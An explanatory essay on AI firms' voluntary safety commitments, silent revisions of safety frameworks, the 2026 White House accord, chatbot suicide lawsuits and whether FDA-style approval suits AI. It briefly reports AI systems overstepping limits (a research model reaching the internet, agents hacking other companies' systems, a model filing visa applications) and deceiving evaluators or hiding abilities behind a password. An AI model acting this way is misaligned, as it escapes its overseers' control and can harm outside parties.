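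The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's wording. Two of the researchers answered every question for every company, based only on what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple got only four, though it had signed just five months before the cut-off. The questions with the highest and lowest scores show what companies were readiest to do:

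| What the company had promised | Companies with published evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the listed dangers | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety team | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
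| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described what its models could do, which also served as advertising, but far fewer showed that they had taken steps customers would hardly notice.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made sound and images, averaging 92 per cent. That figure is slightly inflated, because half the companies made no such models and could get the points without doing anything. The eight that made them averaged 84 per cent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. The paper elsewhere gives that average as 22.9 per cent, which can't be right. There were three questions on weights, and none of the other five companies got all three points, so the 16 companies had at most 10 points out of 48, or 21 per cent.

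These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guarded its model weights well but didn't disclose how scored zero, and there are good security reasons not to disclose this. Some signers also did little model development, so they had few weights to guard. A company could also get a point for publicly describing a practice that worked badly.

The scores also do not show that signing changed any company's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's usual practices already matched the commitments more closely. The White House had no system for monitoring what the companies did. The July 2023 version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any on the market at the time.

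### Newer grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' safety practices more broadly, rather than mainly whether they kept their promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba a D–. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The companies did worst on plans for keeping control of much more powerful systems, where none got above a D+.

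The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their weights for others to examine and adapt. The institute based its scores partly on a survey, and the four companies that did not answer it got the four lowest scores. They may be less careful, or they may have lost marks just for not answering.

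Still, the index and Wang and colleagues both placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta. The difference between the leaders and the rest is probably real, although a C from these reviewers is not directly comparable with 77 or 83 per cent of the 2023 points.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a paper from April 2026, rates the voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six dimensions, and the FDA's regime for AI and the EU's AI Act as failing on none. The two main reasons it gives are that companies can revise their commitments by themselves and that a company that spends less on safety can undercut one that spends more. The ratings cover how well the commitments are designed, so they can't show how often companies broke them.

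### How companies rewrote their safety frameworks

An AI company's safety framework lists dangerous abilities a model might have, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Companies can change these documents, so a company may keep every promise in the current version after removing inconvenient promises that were in the previous version.

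*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares individual commitments across successive versions of documents from seven companies. Of about 300 changes to existing commitments, 230, or about three-quarters, weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these additions are counted as changes, the 230 make up slightly under half of the total.

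A simple count also gives every commitment the same weight, but ten new promises to describe a procedure would not make up for losing one promise to halt a dangerous project.

Companies often did not tell readers what they had changed. They published some account of the revision for 392 of the changes, but those accounts clearly identified only about a third of these changes, left out 30 per cent, and gave only a general hint of the rest. They did not clearly identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened promises, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened them.

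Some of the removed wording was important. Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at substantially speeding up AI research, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. It later dropped the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. The next version made this discretionary, and OpenAI did not include the change among the twelve it listed. xAI revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes.

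Companies handled some revisions better. Google DeepMind's next revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every change to the text for five of its seven revisions.

The exact percentages are uncertain because AI models made by Anthropic did most of the first sorting of the changes, and only Zhu checked the results independently by hand. Two other Anthropic models sorted a sample and got similar overall figures. The finding that weakenings outnumber strengthenings looks fairly reliable, since it holds when any one company is left out.

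#### The promise to pause

Anthropic made the largest revision to its policy in February 2026 and did not publish a marked-up copy. The earlier policy had committed it to pause if it could not make a dangerous model safe enough. A footnote, however, said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a danger threshold without similar safeguards. The new policy loosened the commitment to pause and others that Anthropic had made unilaterally. Zhu counted 56 changes that weakened the policy, four that strengthened it and 26 additions.

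Anthropic was open about this particular change and defended it at length. It argued, roughly, that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers called this moving the goalposts.

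Anthropic's argument may be correct. A company that stops alone loses money and influence, and the danger remains if its rivals catch up. But Anthropic could have foreseen this when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to stop reassures the public mainly because stopping would be expensive, and it reassures them much less if the company can withdraw it when the time to stop approaches.

Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would support a pause if several leading companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. This is what one would expect from firms that would accept safety limits if their competitors had to accept them too. However, the Future of Life Institute notes that the two companies have weakened their own pledges while calling for a general one. The proposals also leave open what would trigger a pause and who would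 decide.

### Pauses, an outside evaluator and three dismissals

OpenAI paused some of its model training more than once in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI then removed live internet access from its largest training runs and set up a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

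OpenAI also halted the release of a new model on 28 September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

No regulator appears to have ordered these pauses, and eleven days without training its best models must have slowed OpenAI somewhat in a close race. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a short delay for safety, but weaker evidence that it would accept a long one. The September pause also came after something had gone wrong, much as English brewers acted quickly in 1900 once they knew about the arsenic.

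Anthropic let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examine internal data on how fast its models were improving. In November 2026 METR published an estimate that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration.

An evaluator that can publish such criticism is much more useful than the auditor who rated the Peanut Corporation's factory "superior". But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a sound reason, but the redactions prevent the public from checking how strong the evidence was.

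Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this judgment on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

In October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that all three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

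An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing what the three researchers sent and what the rules said. A company does have secrets that its staff should not share freely. But even if OpenAI acted fairly, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared this was happening.

### The federal testing framework

The US government also tried to organise voluntary testing. In May 2026, President Trump refused to sign a first version of an order on AI because he thought it might get in the way of the country's lead over China. The order he signed in June asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models before a wider release. Participation was voluntary, and the government would have 30 days to review a model, Newsday reports. An earlier draft had allowed much longer, according to *US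 in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

By comparison, the 1938 drug law gave the FDA sixty days and did not let a manufacturer opt out. Google and Anthropic welcomed the June order (AFP, 2026). On his first day back in office, Trump had scrapped an earlier order that required companies to share safety test results with the government.

Officials and companies spent the summer working out the details, including tests, timetables and who could have access to new models in the United States and abroad. The White House finished the framework in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the text. Without it, outsiders could not judge whether a company had followed the framework or whether the tests were any good. Some secrecy about weapons-related tests is reasonable, but it would hardly justify withholding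 the whole document.

A Commerce Department centre is supposed to work on AI standards independently. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This raised concerns that politics could influence the centre's work.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology leaders signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The six leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

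The text, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, asks each company for four things:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that stop them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
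- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the response.

The accord covers hacking because OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies had already adopted or promised some of the accord's measures.

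Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Semafor described it as "nonbinding" in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and the President's displeasure. The accord suggests that Congress might eventually turn these steps into law.

In October, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to oversee the subject. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission were to lead it, as Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports. On 3 December the SI Force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines, which are listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

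| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

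These deadlines make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But a company can meet that deadline by signing a contract, and the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish. Each company also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat.

Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". A weak control can meet that test, so an honest auditor could pass a company whose precautions are too weak, unless the minimum standards due in January are demanding.

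### How voluntary the arrangements are

Companies had some reason to fear refusing to cooperate. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model, Fable 5, with added safeguards, after an earlier system had proved very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within days the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order the company to suspend the model. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

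So the government could already keep an AI model off the market, at least for a time, without a law on AI safety. The FDA did something similar in 1937, when it used a rule about labels to seize a poison. In both cases, officials could act only if an existing law happened to cover the problem. Export controls are meant for risks to national security and may not cover a model that harms its users in other ways.

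The SI Force's statements have also sounded less voluntary than the accord. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model being tested submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The SI Force told companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

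This resembles the position of the nuclear operators, whose institute worked partly because a regulator backed it. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published rules and an established power to close a reactor, whereas AI companies cannot easily predict whether officials will act against them. On the day of the accord, Trump also promised never to stifle the technology's growth.

The companies have political influence too. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a campaign committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This doesn't show that they got anything in return, and the government restricted an OpenAI model anyway. But the donation is a reason not to rely too heavily on an unwritten threat from the White House.

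### Lawsuits over chatbots

Several families have filed wrongful-death suits against AI companies over the suicides of relatives who had confided in chatbots. According to the Future of Life Institute, a growing number of such suits, including cases against OpenAI and Google, allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. A complaint gives only one side's account, and a court has to test it before it can be treated as fact.

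One of the first lawsuits was Megan Garcia's against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to go ahead, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. Neither the ruling nor the settlement determined whether the chatbot caused the death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking help from his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to get help more than 100 times.

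Both accounts of the Raine case could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and say something harmful in another. Lawyers can examine the conversations, whereas a mother whose baby died in 1890 had no such record of what a morphine syrup had done.

Showing that the conversations caused the deaths is much harder. About nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. If a chatbot had 800 million users with the same suicide rate, around 72,000 of them would die by suicide every year even if it had no effect on anyone. Some would have talked to it about their troubles beforehand. The number of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence of how many deaths chatbots cause, but a chatbot could also cause many deaths without anyone noticing a change in the total.

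Even before a court reaches a verdict, lawsuits can push companies to be more careful, because trials are expensive and newspaper reports of the AI's conversations make the company look bad. Lawsuits put less pressure on companies to prevent harms that leave no transcript or have no obvious victim.

### OpenAI's request for mandatory rules

On 9 September 2026, less than three weeks before the accord, OpenAI asked Congress to make safety rules compulsory for itself and its competitors. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wanted common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, and clear rules on reporting incidents. Developers would have to monitor their models for signs of acting against their makers' intentions, and give prompt written notice if a model got round security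 controls. They would also have to evaluate a model for such behaviour before releasing it.

That last rule would go well beyond the accord, which does not stop a company from releasing a model. OpenAI also backed four California bills. It had earlier opposed another California safety law, which it later wanted to toughen.

Stanciuc cautions that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI can afford large testing teams more easily than a small competitor can. Heinz likewise stood to gain from a ban on benzoate, though its rivals' ketchup probably did need cleaning up. OpenAI may want the rules partly because it can afford them and partly because it can't safely slow down alone. Whatever its motives, its request weakens the claim that voluntary promises are enough, because OpenAI scored higher than any other company on keeping them.

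A week later 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, also called for compulsory rules and independent audits in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). They agreed that the companies had made progress in letting outsiders see their work, but insisted that the government, not the companies, should set the standards. OpenAI's list leaves that question more open, and a rule requiring an evaluation before release does little good if the developer can decide what counts as passing.

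## Whether drug-style regulation fits AI

People who want compulsory safety rules for AI often point to the FDA. The comparison explains well why the public can't protect itself, but it is a weaker guide to how a reviewer would decide that a model was safe. No American or EU law yet requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The laws passed so far mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

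### What an "FDA for AI" would require

Proposals to regulate AI like drugs predate ChatGPT. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) collects several, including Andrew Tutt's 2017 proposal for an "FDA for algorithms". In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked senators for an agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke licences. That year Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley also proposed a licence that would have depended on testing before release.

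Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined approval regulation for AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under approval regulation, a government licence depends on the results of required experiments. Carpenter and Ezell warned that a simple copy of the drug system would fit frontier AI badly, because it is hard to define the "product", nobody can estimate the probability of the worst harms, and several firms may contribute to one finished system. They thought regulators might overcome some of these problems by learning from other AI rules and from better tests.

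*Certified Safe* (2024) accepts many of these difficulties and designs a scheme anyway, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than any model had used at the time. A new agency would control each stage:

| Stage | What the developer would do | What the agency would decide |
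|---|---|---|
| Planning | Report how much computing it intends to use | Whether the model needs review |
| Before training | Submit the design, predicted abilities, safety measures and security of the data centres | Whether training may start |
| During training | Test saved versions of the model against the predictions | Whether to pause training, and what the finished model must prove |
| Before release | Run the agreed experiments and give the agency full access | Whether the developer may release the model, and for what use |
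| After release | Keep testing, report incidents and admit inspectors | Whether to suspend the certificate or fine the developer |

The agency would repeat a sample of the developer's experiments, preferably without saying in advance which ones. If a model was already among the best in the world a third of the way through training, and looked likely to improve much more, the agency could stop the training. These powers go much further than the 1938 drug law, under which Massengill would have faced only one review, just before the elixir went on sale.

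AI Now, a research institute critical of the large technology companies, brought together experts on the FDA and on AI. Its report does not endorse a new agency, and many participants decided against an FDA for AI, at least "in that exact form". They thought FDA-style review suited specific applications better than the general models underneath them. The FDA already reviews medical devices that use AI, and a reviewer can check tumour-detection software against known tumours. For general models, the report recommends at least requiring documentation, including of the training data. It also suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with failures that spread between firms.

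The AI Now Institute also wants developers to show that their products work, because nobody can weigh a risk against an unknown benefit. That seems a modest demand for software that screens job applicants, but it is a much larger one for a chatbot that people use for almost anything. Congress did not require this of drug makers until 1962.

### Where the comparison holds

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can judge the recipe, but cannot tell whether the same model would help a stranger make a biological weapon. People who drank Manchester beer in 1900 could likewise judge its taste but not its safety.

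A product's maker also holds most of the evidence about its safety. Massengill knew which solvent was in its elixir, but the doctors who prescribed it did not. An AI developer knows what data it trained a model on and how often its safeguards failed in testing. Premarket approval gives the developer a reason to produce this evidence, because it cannot sell the model otherwise. AI Now's report draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that companies did much of the research on how drugs work because an agency demanded it.

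Companies can still mislead the regulator that approves their products. *Certified Safe* praises the FAA's record of only two deaths on American commercial flights between 2010 and 2024. But the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after Boeing had concealed information about one of the plane's systems. Two of these aircraft crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

One careless AI developer could also do wide harm, as one careless drug firm did in 1937. The case for a rule is if anything stronger for AI than for drugs, because an AI-assisted attack might harm people who never used the model, just as people could catch typhoid from a neighbour who had drunk contaminated milk.

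Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies have good reason to behave well with the regulator because their future profits depend on getting their next products approved. *Certified Safe* predicts that AI developers will have the same incentive, since new models overtake the best existing ones so quickly. This would probably discourage ordinary cheating, but it might fail if a company thought its next model was valuable enough to use secretly. The scheme's list of problems describes secret use as one of the hardest to solve.

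### Where the comparison breaks down

#### A model keeps changing

Each bottle of the elixir had the same formula, so doctors could have learned about the rest by testing one. But AI developers keep adjusting their models, and customers connect them to new tools. If a developer changed its model every two weeks and each change needed a 30-day review, two or three versions would always be waiting for a decision. *Certified Safe* would let a developer make safety fixes to a released model while the agency repeated some of the tests. This is sensible, but people would be using a version that nobody had fully reviewed.

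Reviewers of a general-purpose model would also have to guess how people will use it because, unlike a drug, it has no dose or condition to treat.

#### People try to make it fail

If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none has a fatal reaction, a statistician can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of fatal reactions is below one in 1,000. AI tests are far cheaper than drug trials, and three million test conversations without a failure would give the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. Even at that rate, a model that held a billion conversations a day could fail up to 1,000 times daily.

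The larger problem is that these calculations assume the tests resemble real use. Patients do not usually try to make a medicine hurt people, but someone who wants a weapon will keep rewording the request until the model helps. A count of failures in ordinary conversations is therefore weak evidence of what such a person could achieve. *Certified Safe* notes that in 2024 researchers were publishing many new ways around models' safeguards every month.

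A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. The proposal cites experiments in which chatbots deceived the people evaluating them, and others in which researchers trained a model to hide its abilities until someone typed a password. Volkswagen similarly fitted 11 million diesel cars with software that cut emissions in the laboratory but not on the road, and regulators learned of it only when an employee told them.

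#### It can be dangerous before anyone sells it

The elixir did not endanger the public while it stayed in Massengill's storeroom. An AI model can do harm before release, because thieves can copy it, the company's staff can misuse it, or it can reach the internet, as OpenAI's research model did in September 2026. A review just before sale would come too late to prevent this, so *Certified Safe* calls for approval before training as well. Modern drug law has a rough equivalent, since the FDA has up to 30 days to review a company's plans for testing a new drug on people before the tests begin.

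#### Nobody has agreed on the tests

The FAA's standards can be exact. For example, an aircraft with two engines must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent at one stage of take-off. No comparable number exists for whether an AI model is safe to release. *Certified Safe* calls it a "deep" problem to write a complete list of requirements for a model, and another to find experiments that would show the model had met them. Carpenter and Ezell add that regulators tend to prepare for harms like those they have already seen, and so may miss a worse one.

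This objection is serious, but the history of drugs weakens it. In 1938 Congress required adequate safety tests without specifying which ones, and the controlled trials that the FDA now expects became standard much later. Even crude animal tests would have stopped the elixir. Similarly, officials don't need an agreed standard to see that a model should not go on sale if it gives a beginner working instructions for a nerve agent.

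A crude test is much better at showing that a product is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. This suggests that it would be more realistic today for a regulator to block models on clear evidence of danger than to certify them as safe. A certificate might do harm if customers trusted it too much, as officials feared with the vaccine licences of 1902.

### Objections to licensing AI

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, told the Financial Times in an interview published on 3 July 2026 that "there will not be an FDA for AI." According to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026), he objected that companies would need "a team of lawyers" to release a model and that a central agency would slow progress.

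Yet the same administration had held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI a few weeks earlier. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator that can order recalls controls releases in practice, which makes it an approval regulator "in all but name". By that standard, the United States had a kind of premarket approval for AI in June 2026, though without published safety criteria.

#### Large firms and captured regulators

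Krishnan's point about lawyers is fair, because a large company can afford them more easily than a small one. AI Now Institute agrees that the FDA's hurdles have reduced competition among drug companies. The usual reply is to regulate only the largest models, which already cost over $100 million each to train in 2024. A firm that can raise that much can pay for a review, and a government could subsidise smaller firms.

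The reply gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. *Certified Safe* compares the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with a better one from late 2023 that had 7 billion. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. The agency would then have to either let dangerous models go unreviewed or lower its threshold and regulate many more firms.

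Firms might also gain influence over their regulator by funding it. AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65 per cent of the FDA's work, although this seems to be the share for human drugs alone. The FDA negotiates with the companies over how it will spend the money. An AI agency might also have to rent computers for its tests from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sell AI themselves. A government could avoid both problems by using taxes to pay for the agency and its own computers.

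#### Delay

Clinical trials can take a decade, but reviewing an AI model could be much faster. *Certified Safe* proposes that the agency and the developer agree on the tests during the months of training, so that less work remains at the end.

However, even a short review hurts an AI developer more than it hurts a drug company. The sixty-day wait in the 1938 law is under 1 per cent of a twenty-year patent, but about a sixth of the useful life of a model that rivals overtake in a year. If the rivals had to wait too, the developer would lose less, but its customers would still get every model two months late.

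Some critics also doubt that the paperwork would achieve much. The R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, put New York's AI safety law on a list of the ten worst kinds of AI legislation and warned of "mountains of paperwork". R Street is right that a form can satisfy a regulator without making anything safer. The remedy is to improve the test rather than drop the paperwork, because the company would still have to file something to prove that it had done the work.

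#### Free speech

Because AI models produce text and pictures, rules limiting their output could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts could strike down even a disclosure requirement. The AI Now Institute discusses a challenge to a Texas law that required social media companies to explain how they moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent the case back to lower courts in 2024 without settling the matter.

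Defenders of disclosure reply that courts have long let governments require companies to disclose plain facts about their products. A rule about the security of model weights, or about whether a model helps people make nerve agents, also has little to do with opinions. The judge in the Character.AI case declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but other courts may disagree.

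#### Foreign competition and open models

Strict American rules might let companies in other countries take the lead, which *Certified Safe* rates a deep problem. Foreign companies would have to pass the same review to sell in the United States, as foreign drug makers do, but the agency could not stop them from training models at home. The scheme would also require better security, which would make it harder for rivals to steal American models. China regulates its own developers too. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before launching a chatbot to the public, though its officials are concerned largely with political content.

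Open models, whose weights anyone can download, fit the drug system worst of all. In 1937 inspectors recovered more than 97 per cent of the elixir. If a developer publishes a model's weights and later finds a danger, thousands of people may have copies, and nobody can force them to give the copies back. Defenders of open models reply that publication lets outsiders find faults and saves small firms from depending on a few large ones. Both sides seem partly right. The inability to recall copies is a reason to test the most capable open models more carefully before release, and the benefits of publication are a reason to leave weaker ones alone.

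### The rules as they stand in December 2026

American states turned away from liability after 2024, when California's governor vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that could have made developers pay for catastrophes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills concentrated on transparency. These are the main laws and proposals:

| Rule | Type | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
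| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | Much the same, with a state oversight office | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure and audit | Much the same, with an independent audit | Signed on 6 July 2026, probably effective in 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Disclosure and testing | Document the model; for the most powerful, also assess and reduce risks | In force since August 2025 |
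| Senate negotiators' draft | Liability and power to block | Take reasonable care; the government could stop an unsafe model | Never passed |
| Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | Emergency shutdown | Provide a "kill switch" | Blocked in September 2026 |

None of the three state laws requires approval before release. They rely on penalties sought by the state and do not give injured people a new right to sue.

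#### California, New York and Illinois

California's law addresses catastrophes, which it defines as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. By number of victims alone, the elixir would have met that threshold, but the St. Louis antitoxin, which killed 13 children, would not have. A chatbot that harmed its users one at a time might not meet it either. The law also gives companies and the public a way to report incidents to the state, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*.

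The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to the rules for selling shares. A company has to describe its risks, but the public, not the state, judges whether its models are good or bad. Disclosure helps if researchers, insurers or large customers read the documents and act on them, but it does little for someone hurt by a model they never chose to use.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* notes that Illinois is the only state to require an outside audit. The auditor must check whether a developer follows its own policies, according to Fortune (2026). As with the September accord's audits, a company with a weak policy could pass easily, but the auditor would catch one that published a strong policy and ignored it.

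The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that nobody, in Illinois or elsewhere, is yet set up to do credible audits. This is a good reason to phase the audits in and check the auditors' work, but a weaker one for having no requirement, because few people will train as auditors until somebody has to hire them.

#### The European Union

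The EU goes further than the states, though it too lets companies release a model without approval. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test for and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. It can also make a company withdraw a model, which by the reasoning of *Certified Safe* comes close to a power of approval.

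Separately, new EU liability rules for defective products are due to cover software, including AI, from 9 December 2026. Injured people will be able to claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. They will still have to show that a defect caused the harm, although courts may presume this in some complicated cases.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, despite federal opposition to state rules, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The state laws make these frameworks compulsory, but the companies still write them.

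#### Congress

President Trump has argued that 50 different sets of state rules would hold companies back. A Chicago grocery wholesaler made the same complaint about food laws before 1906. The complaint is less convincing for the three frontier AI laws, whose definitions and requirements are nearly identical according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis for a national standard.

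Federal proposals to regulate AI multiplied in September 2026. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Hawley, and reports that senators expected none of them to advance. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill forward by unanimous consent, which a single objection can prevent, and the request failed, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

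The negotiators' draft came closest to an FDA for AI. It would have imposed a duty of care on companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September, the talks between the parties had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That same week, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Democrat Mark Warner, who promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

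The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. That might be a good trade if the federal government got the power to block dangerous models and the staff to use it. If a later compromise kept the override but dropped the power to block, companies could end up with fewer duties than Illinois has already given them.
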